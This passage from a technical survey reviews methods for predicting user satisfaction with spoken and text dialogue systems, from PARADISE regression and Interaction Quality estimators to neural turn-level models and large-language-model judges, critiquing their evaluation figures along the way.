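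Agent A's mean score is −0.44 and agent B's is +0.44, although A had higher task success (a kappa of 0.83 against 0.66). A's lead in kappa is about half a standard deviation, which adds 0.19 to its score relative to B's at a weight of 0.40. But A's users needed 27 repairs on average against 10 for B's, a gap of 1.4 standard deviations, which subtracts 1.07 at a weight of 0.78. Success would need nearly three times the weight of repairs for the agents to score equally. User 1, the clearest example, got every value right but needed 30 repair utterances and gave a rating of 1.

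However, half of B's users ended the call with a kappa below 0.5, against a quarter of A's. A railway that cares whether passengers catch their trains could reasonably still choose A, since the formula predicts only how users will rate the call. The difference between the agents also misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.07), and Walker and colleagues call it only a trend. Because the users are invented, the 92% is not evidence of how well the method works on real ones. *Pragmatic Usage of Linear Regression Models for the Prediction of User Judgments* (Engelbrecht and Möller, 2007) reports that PARADISE formulas usually explain less than 60%, even on the dialogues used to set their weights.

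Walker and colleagues also apply the weights to parts of a dialogue. In the part where the agents repair a wrong departure city, A scores −0.28 and B scores 0.45, which suggests that a designer should use B's repair strategy. This assumes that whatever makes people satisfied with a whole call also makes them satisfied with each part of it. Walker and colleagues find this plausible but say it needs testing.

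### Objections to the survey

PARADISE studies have often used the same eight survey questions and added up the answers. The questions ask whether the system was easy to understand, understood the user, had the right pace, and worked as expected; whether the user easily found the wanted message, knew what to say, and would use the system regularly; and how often the system was slow.

*Towards a tool for the Subjective Assessment of Speech System Interfaces (SASSI)* (Hone and Graham, 2000) objects that adding up survey answers makes sense only if all the questions measure the same thing. A system with a clear voice and a poor recogniser could get the same total as one with a muffled voice and an excellent recogniser, even though a designer would need to fix different things in each. Hone and Graham reviewed a ten-question version of the survey along with similar questionnaires, and found that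 researchers had mostly picked the questions by intuition and not shown that the answers were reliable.

Their own data support the objection. They gave 50 statements to users of four speech applications and looked for groups of statements that people answered similarly. The 214 completed questionnaires suggested six separate factors: accuracy, likeability, mental effort, annoyance, speed, and "habitability", which is roughly whether users know what to say and what the system is doing. They also cite a large experiment with another questionnaire, in which the overall rating did not differ between versions of an interface with perfect, intermediate and low recognition accuracy. The experiment did not use the PARADISE survey, but it shows how an average can hide a difference that users would surely notice.

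Hone and Graham recommend asking several questions about each factor. They argue that analysing single questions would not solve the problem, because people interpret the same wording differently. Larsen (2003), in *Assessment of spoken dialogue system usability*, also found that researchers rarely validate such scales, including PARADISE's. An established replacement was slow to arrive, and in *Usability measurement for speech systems*, Hone (2014) was still asking colleagues to help collect the data needed to validate her own questionnaire.

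### Moving the formula to another system

Walker and colleagues urge caution in applying a formula to other agents or tasks. They propose refitting it on a series of different systems to see which factors remain important.

Hajdinjak and Mihelič, in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (2006), predicted user satisfaction with two versions of a Slovenian telephone service for weather forecasts. In both experiments, a hidden person interpreted what callers said. That person also decided how to reply in one experiment, with 76 users, while a program called the dialogue manager decided in the other, with 68 users. Hajdinjak and Mihelič tried 25 possible predictors and fitted one formula to the total score on all eight survey questions and another to the score on the four questions that they thought reflected the dialogue manager's work.

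| | A person chose the replies (76 users) | A program chose the replies (68 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictors of overall satisfaction | "No data" replies (−0.69), directions to other available data (−0.16) | Share of checking moves (−0.30), elapsed time (−0.23), κ (+0.18) |
| Variance explained | 58% | 26% |
| Predictors of satisfaction with the dialogue manager | "No data" replies (−0.61), directions to other available data (−0.16), user's belief that the task was complete (+0.21) | Share of checking moves (−0.35), κ (+0.35), share of replies that gave data (+0.35), share of abandoned requests (−0.17) |
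| Variance explained | 59% | 46% |

In each row, the two versions of the service share no predictors. The figures for explained variance are also inflated, because Hajdinjak and Mihelič removed about 10% of the observations as outliers. With those observations included, the formulas for overall satisfaction explained 44% and 18% of the variance.

They think the predictors changed because the dialogue managers behaved differently. The program consistently steered callers towards forecasts that existed, so "no data" replies may have stopped bothering people. Chance could also have contributed, since 25 candidate predictors are a lot for about 70 users. Either way, a team cannot rely on a formula fitted to one version of a system to judge the next, which is the main reason a developer would want one.

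Formulas also predict less well for new users. The formula fitted to novices, for example, explained 4% of the variation among experienced users. Engelbrecht and Möller measured this loss in two laboratory studies, one in which 28 people operated lamps and a video recorder by voice, and another in which 40 people searched for restaurants in Bochum by telephone. The formulas explained 58% and 47% of the variance in users' ratings of overall quality when the same dialogues were used for fitting and testing. When the researchers predicted each user's ratings with a formula fitted to everyone else, the figures fell to 20% and 24%.

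They are nevertheless fairly optimistic, because an evaluator rarely needs the rating of a single call. Averaging the predictions for each version of a system led to much the same decisions as the real ratings. For the home system, both sets of averages dropped sharply once the recogniser got fewer than 73% of words right. For the restaurant line, both showed that people disliked the synthetic voice, although the predictions missed the differences between the recorded human voices. The test was easier than it looks, because leaving out one user still left other people's calls with the same version in the data. It shows that a formula can average out differences between people, but not that it can rate a version it has no data on. Later papers from the same laboratory still describe a model that works across systems as an unsolved problem, including *A Closer Look at Quality Judgments of Spoken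 Dialog Systems* (Engelbrecht, Hartard and colleagues, 2009) and *Improving Cross Database Prediction of Dialogue Quality Using Mixture of Experts* (Engelbrecht, Ketabdar and Möller, 2010).

### Estimating quality during a call

PARADISE suits evaluation after a dialogue ends, but a live system needs an estimate that is updated during the dialogue. Schmitt and colleagues built an estimator for this purpose from the Pittsburgh bus calls they had rated for Interaction Quality, the running score that starts at 5 in every call.

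For each exchange, a program extracts 47 measurements from the system's log. They include whether the recogniser accepted the caller's words and its confidence score, whether the caller interrupted, asked for help or pressed a key instead of speaking, whether the system was repeating a question, and how long the call had lasted. Many of them also appear as totals for the whole call and for the last three exchanges, because four rejected answers in a row matter more than one. A support vector machine then predicts the score from these measurements. It separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap on either side, and it combines several boundaries to separate five scores.

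With the 20 most useful measurements, the unweighted average recall was 0.62, where chance is 0.20. With the recogniser's measurements alone, it was 0.60, and the most informative single measurement was the number of rejected answers so far. Adding hand-made labels of the caller's anger barely improved recall, perhaps because the callers were very angry in only 5% of turns.

Schmitt and colleagues also tried a linear formula like PARADISE's, but it reached only 0.46 and its weights made little sense. The number of system turns raised the predicted score, the number of user turns lowered it by nearly as much, and successful recognition lowered it too. The two turn counts rise together in any call, and Hajdinjak and Mihelič warn that regression weights become unstable when predictors correlate this strongly. The rating rules probably made the problem worse, because every call starts at 5, so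 anything that accumulates during a call, including successes, tends to go with lower scores.

Schmitt and colleagues advised against immediately using even the better model in a live system. Such a system has to act on low scores, and the model's predictions of a 2 were right half the time.

In *Analysis of an Extended Interaction Quality Corpus* (2015), Ultes, Platero Sánchez and colleagues tested the approach on an updated version of the same bus line. They collected ratings for 201 calls from 2007, using the same rules as for the 2006 calls. The mean score rose from 3.39 to 4.46, which they think may reflect improvements to the system. Recall on the 2007 calls was 0.46 for a model trained on calls from that year and 0.33 for one trained on the 2006 calls. Recall on the 2006 calls similarly fell from 0.51 to 0.39 when the model was trained on the 2007 calls instead.

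The same-year figures are probably too high. Ultes and colleagues split the data by exchange rather than by call, so the training data included exchanges from nearly every call in the test set. Ratings of neighbouring exchanges normally differ by at most a point, which makes the test ratings easy to guess. For the next release of a system, a developer should expect results closer to the cross-year figures.

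Stoyanchev, Maiti and Bangalore (2017), in *Predicting Interaction Quality in Customer Service Dialogs*, applied a model trained on bus calls to dialogues from commercial call centres. They rated 60 short dialogues about devices and 60 about hospitality, and used only measurements that do not depend on the topic. The bus model's predictions correlated with the raters' scores at ρ = 0.50 for devices and 0.37 for hospitality. Models trained on each company's own dialogues reached 0.53 and 0.57. Adding 30 local dialogues to the bus data raised the correlations to 0.54 and 0.46. This is encouraging for a team with little data, but the test contained few low-scoring turns. Only 21 of the 408 device turns had a score of 1 or 2, and the bus model gave many of the best turns a 3 or a 4.

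### Amazon's estimator for Alexa

Bodigutla and colleagues trained an estimator on the 30,500 Alexa turns that annotators had rated for Response Quality, in which each response gets its own score. To the usual logs of recogniser confidence, utterance length and timing, they added five kinds of measurement meant to work in any domain:

- whether the user's next request rephrases the current one
- how many words the request and the response share
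- how popular the topic is among all Alexa users
- whether the response contains an apology or a refusal
- how varied the session's topics are

The best model was gradient boosting, which builds many decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions about the measurements), each correcting errors of the earlier trees. Its predictions correlated with the annotators' ratings at 0.79 across the 26 domains in the training data and at 0.67 on 200 turns from an application that it had not trained on. A simple linear model reached 0.62 on those 200 turns. The difference between the two models there is within the margin of error, so the extra complexity may matter less in a new domain.

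Removing the apology detector lowered the correlation in the new application from 0.67 to 0.50. The detector is useful because Alexa tends to answer requests it can't handle with a sentence like "Sorry, I don't know that one". It would be much less useful for a system that fails without apologizing. The rephrasing measurement depends on the user's next request, so the estimator cannot make its full prediction until the user has spoken again.

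All these correlations are with annotators' ratings. *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, the longer version of the work, also predicts users' own ratings of whole dialogues. Five novices and five experienced Alexa users pursued 40 goals and gave 1,042 ratings. The best model's predictions correlated with these ratings at 0.60. Without the average predicted turn rating as an input, the correlation was almost the same (0.58), but accuracy in separating satisfied from dissatisfied users was 68% instead of 79%. The test set was a random tenth of the dialogues, so it almost certainly contained the same ten people as the training data.

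### When counts and logs are enough

For text, an alternative to counting is to use a pretrained language model to turn each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and then predict satisfaction from the embeddings with a regression. *Comparing Pre-Trained Embeddings and Domain-Independent Features for Regression-Based Evaluation* (Georgila, 2024) compared the two approaches on 1,006 calls to eight flight-booking systems, with user ratings from 1 to 5. The counts were 17 simple measurements, such as the length of the call, the number of details the system had filled in, its word error rate and how often the user asked to start over. Embeddings alone usually predicted the ratings better than counts alone, and the two together did best.

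Predictions from embeddings alone had a typical error of about 1.2 to 1.4 points on the five-point scale, depending on the question. If ratings were spread evenly from 1 to 5, always guessing 3 would give an error of 1.4. Text therefore does not make log data obsolete, and neither source predicts an individual's rating well.

Counts and logs suit spoken systems best, because the failures of these systems often show up as events that can be counted, such as rejected answers, repeated questions and callers asking for a person. A few hundred rated dialogues can be enough to fit a model, and a designer can use the model's most important measurements to decide what to fix first. The predictions are more trustworthy when averaged over many calls to one system than for single calls. After a substantial change to the system, the team should rate a new sample and fit the model again.

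Predicting satisfaction from counts and logs is a poor choice when failures look like successes in the log. If a hotel booking system confirms the wrong night and the guest hangs up without noticing, the call is short and contains no repair, rejection or apology, so the model would probably rate it highly. PARADISE's kappa would reflect the error, but only in a test where the evaluator set the scenario and has a record of the correct night, which live calls lack.

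## Predicting satisfaction turn by turn with neural networks

Counts and logs can miss a mistake that is plain in the text, such as offering a guest Saturday when they asked for Friday. Neural networks can use the text itself, and between about 2019 and 2023 researchers built a series of them that estimate satisfaction after each turn, mostly from the words of the dialogue.

### From words to a probability for each rating

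A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns each word of a conversation into a vector (a list of numbers) and combines these vectors into one that represents the dialogue so far. Recurrent networks, such as the GRU and the LSTM, go through the words in order and update a running summary after each one. Transformers relate all the words to one another at once using attention, which calculates how much each word should count. BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, had already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text, so a team can adapt it with fewer rated dialogues.

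The last layer of the network outputs one score z for each satisfaction level, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(level k) = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Suppose that after the Saturday offer the scores for dissatisfied, neutral and satisfied are 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the estimate is "dissatisfied". During training, the penalty is −ln of the probability the network gave to the annotators' label. If the annotators also chose "dissatisfied", the penalty is 0.41, and if they chose "satisfied", it is 2.41. The training program then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, and repeats this over thousands of turns. The network learns only from examples of which texts go with which labels and is never given a definition of satisfaction.

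### Predicting the user's rating and next action

Sun and colleagues, who made the USS dataset, set a task with two outputs. Given the dialogue context U, the model has to predict the user's satisfaction s and next action a, which they write as P(a, s | U). The rules of probability split this into two parts:

P(a, s | U) = P(s | U) · P(a | U, s)

P(s | U) is an ordinary satisfaction estimator, and P(a | U, s) predicts which category of action, such as "affirm", "negate" or "request alternatives", a user with that level of satisfaction will take next. Sun and colleagues trained a separate model for each. The action model takes the context and a satisfaction rating, which comes from the annotators in training and from the satisfaction model in testing, because a new dialogue has no annotators. In the hotel example, the satisfaction model might output 2 after the Saturday offer, and the action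 model, given the dialogue and that rating, might output "negate".

This counts as simulating a user because the program produces a reaction and a next move as well as a score for the system. Older simulators supply the task details however the system behaves. Sun and colleagues wanted the simulated user to behave differently when annoyed, and they had some evidence that people do. They asked 12 experts to study 20 customer-service dialogues each. When the system failed to understand the user's needs, about 64% of users gave more information, 17% switched to human customer service and 10% quit.

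The simulation picks an action but doesn't write the user's message. *A Multi-Task Based Neural Model to Simulate Users in Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Kim and Lipani, 2022) adds this step by training one network, T5, to generate the rating, the action and the message as text. As *EmoUS* (2023) points out, this simulator still has no goal, and neither does the formula above. A simulated guest has no information about Friday unless the dialogue already mentions it. Sun and colleagues also report no version of the action model without the satisfaction input, so their results do not show whether that input helps.

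### The recurrent and BERT baselines

Sun and colleagues compared three kinds of satisfaction model. The simplest fed word frequencies, the length of the last message and its position in the dialogue to standard classifiers, such as the gradient-boosting classifier XGBoost. The recurrent models included a hierarchical GRU (HiGRU), which follows the structure of a dialogue by summarising the words of each message and then the messages themselves. The BERT model took the whole dialogue as one long sequence. Because most turns in USS have a rating of 3, they repeated turns with other ratings in the training data to stop the models from always predicting 3.

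They conclude that the neural networks outperform the simpler models and that HiGRU is the best overall. The ranking is roughly right, but the scores are very low. The table gives the best result of any model on each corpus. The last column shows the F1 from flagging every turn as dissatisfied, calculated from the number of low ratings in USS.

| Corpus | Best average recall (chance 0.20) | Best F1 for dissatisfied turns | F1 from flagging every turn |
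|---|---|---|---|
| JDDC | 0.339 | 0.185 | 0.17 |
| SGD | 0.293 | 0.086 | 0.11 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.256 | 0.238 | 0.11 |
| ReDial | 0.261 | 0.125 | 0.12 |
| CCPE | 0.237 | 0.274 | 0.36 |

The rule beats every model on SGD and CCPE. MultiWOZ is the only dataset where the best network finds dissatisfied turns much better than the rule does, and there its average recall over the five ratings is barely above chance. That average also depends heavily on a few turns, because MultiWOZ has only six turns rated 5. Getting one more of them right raises the average by about 0.03, as much as BERT's lead over HiGRU (0.256 against 0.225).

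One column of the original results, the rank correlations (ρ), can't be right as it stands and is best ignored. It looks much better, with values of up to 0.886 on MultiWOZ, which would be closer agreement than the three trained raters of the Pittsburgh bus calls had with one another (0.72). XGBoost has a ρ of 0.690 on MultiWOZ, but its average recall of 0.200, kappa of 0.002 and F1 of 0.001 are what a model would get by answering 3 nearly every time, and such a model could hardly rank turns at all. On SGD, XGBoost has a lower kappa than the support vector machine (0.011 against 0.074) but a far higher ρ (0.442 against 0.169). Sun and colleagues remark that XGBoost is weak on everything except ρ but do not explain why.

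Kim and Lipani report much higher results on the same data, with an average recall of 0.57 and a kappa of 0.77 on MultiWOZ, but there is reason to doubt these too. They also copied the turns with ratings other than 3, multiplying their number by 7.5 on MultiWOZ, and varied the copies by swapping words, inserting synonyms or translating into another language and back. Their paper describes this step before the split into training and test data. If they worked in that order, altered copies of the same turn ended up in both sets, and the network could recognise test turns from the copies it was trained on. The drop in recall to between 0.23 and 0.28 on corpora outside the training data fits this explanation.

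### Learning how much each turn counts

The Interaction Quality estimators of the previous section needed hand-built running totals, such as the number of rejected answers so far. A recurrent network keeps its own running summary, so it needs only measurements of single exchanges. According to *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020), the best Interaction Quality results came from Ultes (2019), who used a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) with attention, which processes the exchanges both forwards and backwards and learns how much weight to give each one.

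The Amazon team applied the idea to Alexa. Their earlier model predicted a user's rating of a whole dialogue partly from the average of the turn ratings, which treats every turn as equally important. The new model is a BiLSTM that predicts both the annotators' Response Quality rating for each turn and the user's own rating of the dialogue. For the dialogue rating, it combines its summary of the whole dialogue with a weighted average of its turn ratings, whose weights are learned. Its inputs are embeddings of the request and the response, along with measurements such as the speech recogniser's confidence.

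Users' ratings are noisier than annotators', so the model also learns how far to trust each kind. It minimises

L = L_t / (2σ_t²) + L_d / (2σ_d²) + log σ_t + log σ_d

where L_t and L_d are the average squared errors on turn and dialogue ratings, and σ_t and σ_d are estimates of the noise in each. A larger σ makes the corresponding errors count less, and the log terms keep σ from growing without limit. The learned σ_d² was 1.2 times σ_t², so the model treated users' ratings as slightly noisier.

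On 3,129 dialogues from 28 domains and two dialogue systems, the joint model's predictions correlated with users' ratings at 0.70. The team's earlier gradient-boosting model reached 0.63, and a BiLSTM with attention but no embeddings reached 0.43. Most of the gain from 0.43 to 0.70 probably comes from the text, which the weaker network had no access to, rather than the joint design. A plain BiLSTM with embeddings and the same measurements, but without joint training or turn weights, reached 0.66, and the margins of error on these figures are about 0.06.

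The published examples also suggest that the turn weights have little effect. In a twelve-turn dialogue about the film *Hustlers*, the system plays the wrong soundtrack and repeatedly lists another film. As Bodigutla and colleagues say, the model gives failures more weight, but the difference in this dialogue is small. The failed turns get weights of 0.087 to 0.090 and the successful ones 0.073 to 0.079, where equal weights would be 0.083. The weighted average of the predicted turn ratings is 2.54, compared with a plain average of 2.65.

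In another of their examples, the system cannot book a restaurant table, and the user says "Ok" and stops. The model predicts a rating of 2.3, but the user gave a 4. The researchers call this user generous and acknowledge that the model does not account for individual preferences. An outside reader would probably also have guessed too low.

### Following what the user does

A dialogue act is a label for what someone does by saying something, such as requesting, confirming or rejecting. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *User Satisfaction Estimation with Sequential Dialogue Act Modeling in Goal-oriented Conversational Systems*, compare two shopping dialogues that both end with the customer asking for manual service, but only one is rated satisfactory. In that dialogue, the customer moves naturally from one topic to the next, while in the other, the customer keeps repeating the same acts.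 The sequence of acts therefore helps distinguish the two dialogues, even though the final act is the same.

Their model, USDA, applies BERT to each exchange and then a second transformer to the sequence of exchanges, which avoids BERT's limit of 512 tokens (words or parts of words). It predicts the act behind each user message. Two GRUs then go through the dialogue, one following its content and the other its acts, and the model mixes their outputs:

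o = g · o_act + (1 − g) · o_content

Here g is a number between 0 and 1 that the model calculates for each dialogue. When a corpus has no act labels, USDA clusters similar messages and uses the clusters in place of the labels. The researchers also trained the network on two tasks that need no annotators, which were detecting a system reply taken from a different dialogue and detecting missing or shuffled exchanges.

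Learning acts and satisfaction together raised the F1, averaged over three satisfaction classes, from 48.9 to 50.6 on MultiWOZ and from 57.0 to 60.1 on SGD (on a scale of 0 to 100). On the shopping corpus, JDDC, the clusters worked better than the real labels. JDDC has 236 act categories, which the model recognised poorly. Except for film recommendations, g was usually below one half, so the content mattered more than the acts.

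Deng and colleagues also changed the task in two ways that later papers adopted, so their results can't be compared with those of Sun and colleagues. One change is that the input now ends with the user's latest message, which makes this after-utterance prediction. The USS annotators rated each point before reading that message, so the model receives information that they did not have. On MultiWOZ, the act sequences that the model associates with satisfaction include a thank-you followed by a goodbye.

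Deng and colleagues also replaced the five ratings with three classes, depending on whether the average rating is below, equal to or above 3. This almost removes the label skew. On MultiWOZ, 27% of turns are now dissatisfied, whereas only 6% had a rating of 1 or 2 in the original table. This is probably because a single annotator can now decide the class. If two annotators give a turn a 3 and the third gives it a 2, the average is 2.67 and the turn counts as dissatisfied. The new classes are easier to train on, but most annotators probably found many of the "dissatisfied" turns normal.

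### Carrying dissatisfaction forward

Ye, Hu and Yilmaz (2023), in *Modeling User Satisfaction Dynamics in Dialogue via Hawkes Process*, object that earlier estimators predict the satisfaction of each turn independently. A guest who has just had to correct the date is likely to judge the next reply more harshly. Their model, ASAP, borrows from the Hawkes process, a model of events that make further events more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. The rate at which events are expected at time t, called the intensity, is

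λ(t) = μ(t) + Σ ψ(t − t_i), summed over past events t_i < t

where μ is the base rate and ψ is the extra contribution of each past event, which usually fades with time.

As an invented example, suppose that an event in the hotel dialogue is a moment of dissatisfaction, the base rate is 0.2 per turn and ψ(Δ) = e^(−Δ). The Saturday offer causes an event at turn 1. When the system confirms Friday at turn 2, the intensity is 0.2 + e^(−1) = 0.57. If the guest then asks about breakfast and parking, the intensity falls to 0.34 at turn 3 and 0.25 at turn 4. If the system had offered Friday straight away, the intensity would have stayed at 0.2.

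Ye and colleagues had to adapt this formula, because a Hawkes process predicts when the next event will happen, while a satisfaction estimator has to output exactly one level at every turn. They treat each of the K satisfaction levels as a type of event and fix the total intensity at 1, so that the intensity of level k is its probability:

λ_k(t) = exp(f_k(MLP_k(c_t) + MLP_k(x_t))) / Σ_j exp(f_j(MLP_j(c_t) + MLP_j(x_t)))

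The vector c_t represents the text of the dialogue up to turn t, and x_t the sequence of satisfaction estimates up to that turn. Each MLP is a small network that turns a vector into a score for one level. f is the softplus function, f(y) = β·ln(1 + e^(y/β)), which makes any score positive. If β is 1, exp(f(y)) is 1 + e^y.

The next table applies this formula to the second hotel turn, again with invented scores. In both cases the turn is a confirmed booking and an "OK" from the guest, and only the history differs.

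| Level at turn 2 | Score from the text | Score from the history, after the Saturday offer | Probability | Score from the history, if turn 1 went well | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied | 0 | +1 | 0.29 | −1 | 0.07 |
| Neutral | 1 | +0.5 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Satisfied | 2 | −1 | 0.29 | +0.5 | 0.72 |

For "satisfied" after the Saturday offer, the total score is 2 − 1 = 1, which gives 1 + e¹ = 3.72. The other two levels give 3.72 and 5.48, so the probability of "satisfied" is 3.72 / 12.92 = 0.29. The early mistake changes the estimate for the same reply from satisfied to neutral.

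This formula keeps little of the Hawkes process. It has no fixed rate of decay, and past events can lower an intensity as well as raise it. It is in effect a softmax classifier with a second input, the history of estimates. That input seems to help, since ASAP did better than the same network without it on both corpora Ye and colleagues used for the comparison. ASAP's estimates still got worse late in long dialogues, though less so than without the history. Because the history consists of the model's own estimates, not real ratings, a wrong estimate at turn 1 can also distort the estimate at turn 2.

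### Checking the user's stated preferences

None of these models has an explicit list of what the user asked for. *Schema-Guided User Satisfaction Modeling for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (Feng, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) uses the task's schema, a list of attributes that a request can specify, such as a restaurant's city and price range. Its model, SG-USM, estimates how far the dialogue fulfilled each attribute and how important the attribute is, and predicts satisfaction from both.

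To estimate fulfilment, BERT turns each attribute's description into a vector, and attention picks out the turns relevant to it. To estimate importance, the model finds the attributes closest in meaning to each turn and counts them over a whole collection of dialogues. It divides each count by ln(j + 1), where j is the turn number, so an attribute that comes up in turn 1 counts 2.6 times as much as one that first comes up in turn 5. Estimating importance doesn't require ratings, so the researchers could add 4,000 unrated dialogues per corpus to improve the estimates.

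In one of their examples, a user wants a gynaecologist in New York and the system finds another kind of doctor. SG-USM correctly predicts dissatisfaction because the attribute "type" is important and not fulfilled, while USDA predicts incorrectly. A person would explain the failure in much the same way as SG-USM. But the importance weights are the same for every user, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, so a hotel guest who cares most about step-free access is assigned the average guest's priorities. The model also does not check the booking record, so it would count a false confirmation as fulfilment.

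### How the models compare, and what replaced them

The F1 scores below are averages over the three classes on the USS corpora. Random guessing would score about 33. For USDA, the table lists the score of the best version on each corpus.

| Model | MultiWOZ | SGD | JDDC | ReDial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiGRU | 43.7 | 47.5 | 52.0 | 43.5 |
| BERT | 45.9 | 53.7 | 59.5 | 50.0 |
| USDA | 50.6 | 60.1 | 64.0 | 55.5 |
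| SG-USM | 50.9 | 60.2 | 63.5 | 54.5 |
| ASAP | 55.0 | 62.1 | 65.3 | 61.6 |

Feng and colleagues report that SG-USM beats USDA on all four corpora, but they compared it with the version of USDA that does not use dialogue acts. SG-USM is about equal to the best versions of USDA. Small gaps mean little here, since Ye and colleagues got 45.4 when they reran the version without dialogue acts on MultiWOZ, while Deng and colleagues had reported 48.9. ASAP leads on MultiWOZ and ReDial by enough to take seriously, but it still misclassifies 44% of MultiWOZ turns.

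Since 2024, research has mostly moved from these models to large language models, which can judge a conversation from written instructions without thousands of rated turns. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists USDA and ASAP as earlier work, alongside newer methods in which a language model writes readable scoring criteria. *A benchmark for joint dialogue satisfaction, emotion recognition, and emotion state transition* (2026) also describes language models as the new direction, but notes that long conversations remain difficult without information about the user's emotions.

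Higher scores on these benchmarks did not prompt the change, at least at first. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on the same three-class task. On MultiWOZ, GPT-4 with three examples in its prompt had an F1 of 43.8, ASAP had 54.9, and the paper's own method, PRAISE, had 57.3. PRAISE uses a language model to write criteria such as "User thanks for solving problem quickly" and then a simple regression to apply them.

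GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the comparison favours models trained on USS. Thousands of examples can teach a network when the annotators gave a 3, but three examples are too few for a language model to infer this. ASAP's advantage may therefore come partly from having learned how those annotators used the scale, which would help little in predicting how a real hotel guest feels.

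## Predicting satisfaction with large language models

A large language model (LLM) is a transformer that has learned to predict the next token in a huge body of text and then to follow instructions, so a developer can describe satisfaction in a prompt and ask for a rating. Developers can also have the model derive a rubric from rated conversations, predict the rating from the model's internal activations, or give it information about the individual user.

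### Prompting with a scale and a few examples

In an early test of prompting, Hu, Feng and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to predict satisfaction in *Unlocking the Potential of User Feedback*. Their prompt described the task, the criteria for each score and the data format, and included up to six example dialogues along with the dialogue to rate. It also asked for an explanation, because models often answer better when they write out their reasoning. A short program then extracted the score. Like the USS annotators, ChatGPT did not see the user's next message. Hu and colleagues call ChatGPT a user simulator, but it only rates replies and does not write the user's messages.

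The table compares it with a BERT model trained on rated dialogues. The last row is calculated from the share of 3 ratings in USS. F1 is averaged over the five ratings.

| | MultiWOZ accuracy | MultiWOZ F1 | SGD accuracy | SGD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained BERT | 85.4 | 27.1 | 77.8 | 27.0 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 61.1 | 19.1 | 51.6 | 19.4 |
| ChatGPT, with examples | 78.1 | 21.1 | 72.6 | 23.6 |
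| Always answering 3 | 89 | 19 | 83 | 18 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT is comparable to trained BERT, but always answering 3 is more accurate than either. Adding examples to the prompt raised ChatGPT's accuracy by 17 points on MultiWOZ and 21 on SGD. Its average recall over the five ratings rose only from 19.1 to 20.8 on MultiWOZ and fell from 26.6 to 23.1 on SGD. The examples probably mainly led it to answer 3 more often.

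Prompting is still popular because it needs almost no rated data and works with any model. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) uses DeepSeek's reasoning model to score user satisfaction with replies in programming conversations from 1 to 5. The scale comes from WildBench, a benchmark for LLM replies, and runs from severe problems to a reply that exceeds expectations, so it describes the reply more than the user. The researchers also reviewed conversations by hand and noticed that dissatisfied users often write "don't", "no" or "not" in their next message and that satisfied users say thanks, so they combined the model's scores with an analysis of such words. Negations are weak evidence of dissatisfaction in programming, though, because "the button should not be blue" can be an ordinary new request.

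### Faults of generated scores

LLMs tend to score most conversations near the middle of the scale, which makes good and bad conversations hard to tell apart. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BoRP*, a paper from Alibaba, call this central-tendency bias and also report that a model's scores can be too high overall. They asked Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's large commercial model, to rate how wordy replies were in HelpSteer2, a public set of rated assistant replies. Its scores had a linear correlation of 0.62 with the human ratings but a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.15, so the model ranked replies reasonably well but used the scale differently from people.

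Instead of rating a conversation on a scale, a model can choose the more satisfying of two conversations, but models rarely judge the two to be equal. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, human annotators answered "About the same" in 22% of their ratings, while Gemma 4 did so for 0.6% of pairs and GPT-5-mini for 7.4%. Excluding ties, the models agreed with people 76% of the time, more often than two people agreed with each other (65%). The models' preferences are therefore informative when one conversation is clearly better, but the models will also choose one when people see no difference.

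Small changes to the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. The Alibaba team asked three models to score 700 conversations with the company's assistant, varying only whether the model explained its score. The table gives the alpha between the models' scores and experts' scores.

| Model | Explanation, then score | Score, then explanation | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
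| Qwen3-14B | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Explaining first, which is common advice, gave the worst result for all three models, although the difference was large only for the oldest. The best format also depends on the model, so a team that changes models should test its prompt again.

Results also depend on which messages the prompt includes. Saito and colleagues had GPT-5.1 look for dissatisfaction in their ChatGPT dialogues without giving it examples. The area under its precision–recall curve was 25.9% when it saw only the user's next message, but 19.9%, close to chance (17.8%), when it also saw the reply that the user was reacting to. In one case, the user pasted a line of code unrelated to the reply, and GPT-5.1 mistook the change of topic for dissatisfaction.

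A small BERT model trained on the same data produced the figure of about 33% mentioned earlier. Its advantage may be partly an artefact, because messages from one dialogue could end up in both the training and the test data.

Comparing a message with the user's previous one can help. Saito and colleagues turned messages into embeddings and searched for unusual ones, without asking a model for a score. With one such detector, the area rose from 20.0% to 32.8% when the embedding also covered the previous message. The messages that benefited were short, averaging 10 words. For example, one user asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop and then wrote only "SHORTER", which is hard to interpret without the earlier request.

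### Learning a written rubric

A rubric gives the model specific things to check. Lin, Neville and colleagues introduced a method called SPUR in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (2024), in which an LLM writes the rubric itself from rated conversations:

1. Extraction. The model receives each conversation with its rating and lists reasons why the user was satisfied or dissatisfied.
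2. Summary. The model merges these reasons into a short list of signs of satisfaction and another of signs of dissatisfaction.
3. Scoring. The model checks a new conversation against both lists and estimates satisfaction from the matches.

If the guest in the hotel dialogue had given it a low rating, the extraction step might produce "The user had to give the date twice". The summary step could then merge this with "The user repeated the budget" from another conversation into a general item about repeating details. The next table shows the hotel dialogue scored with an invented six-item rubric.

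| Rubric item | Matches? |
|---|---|
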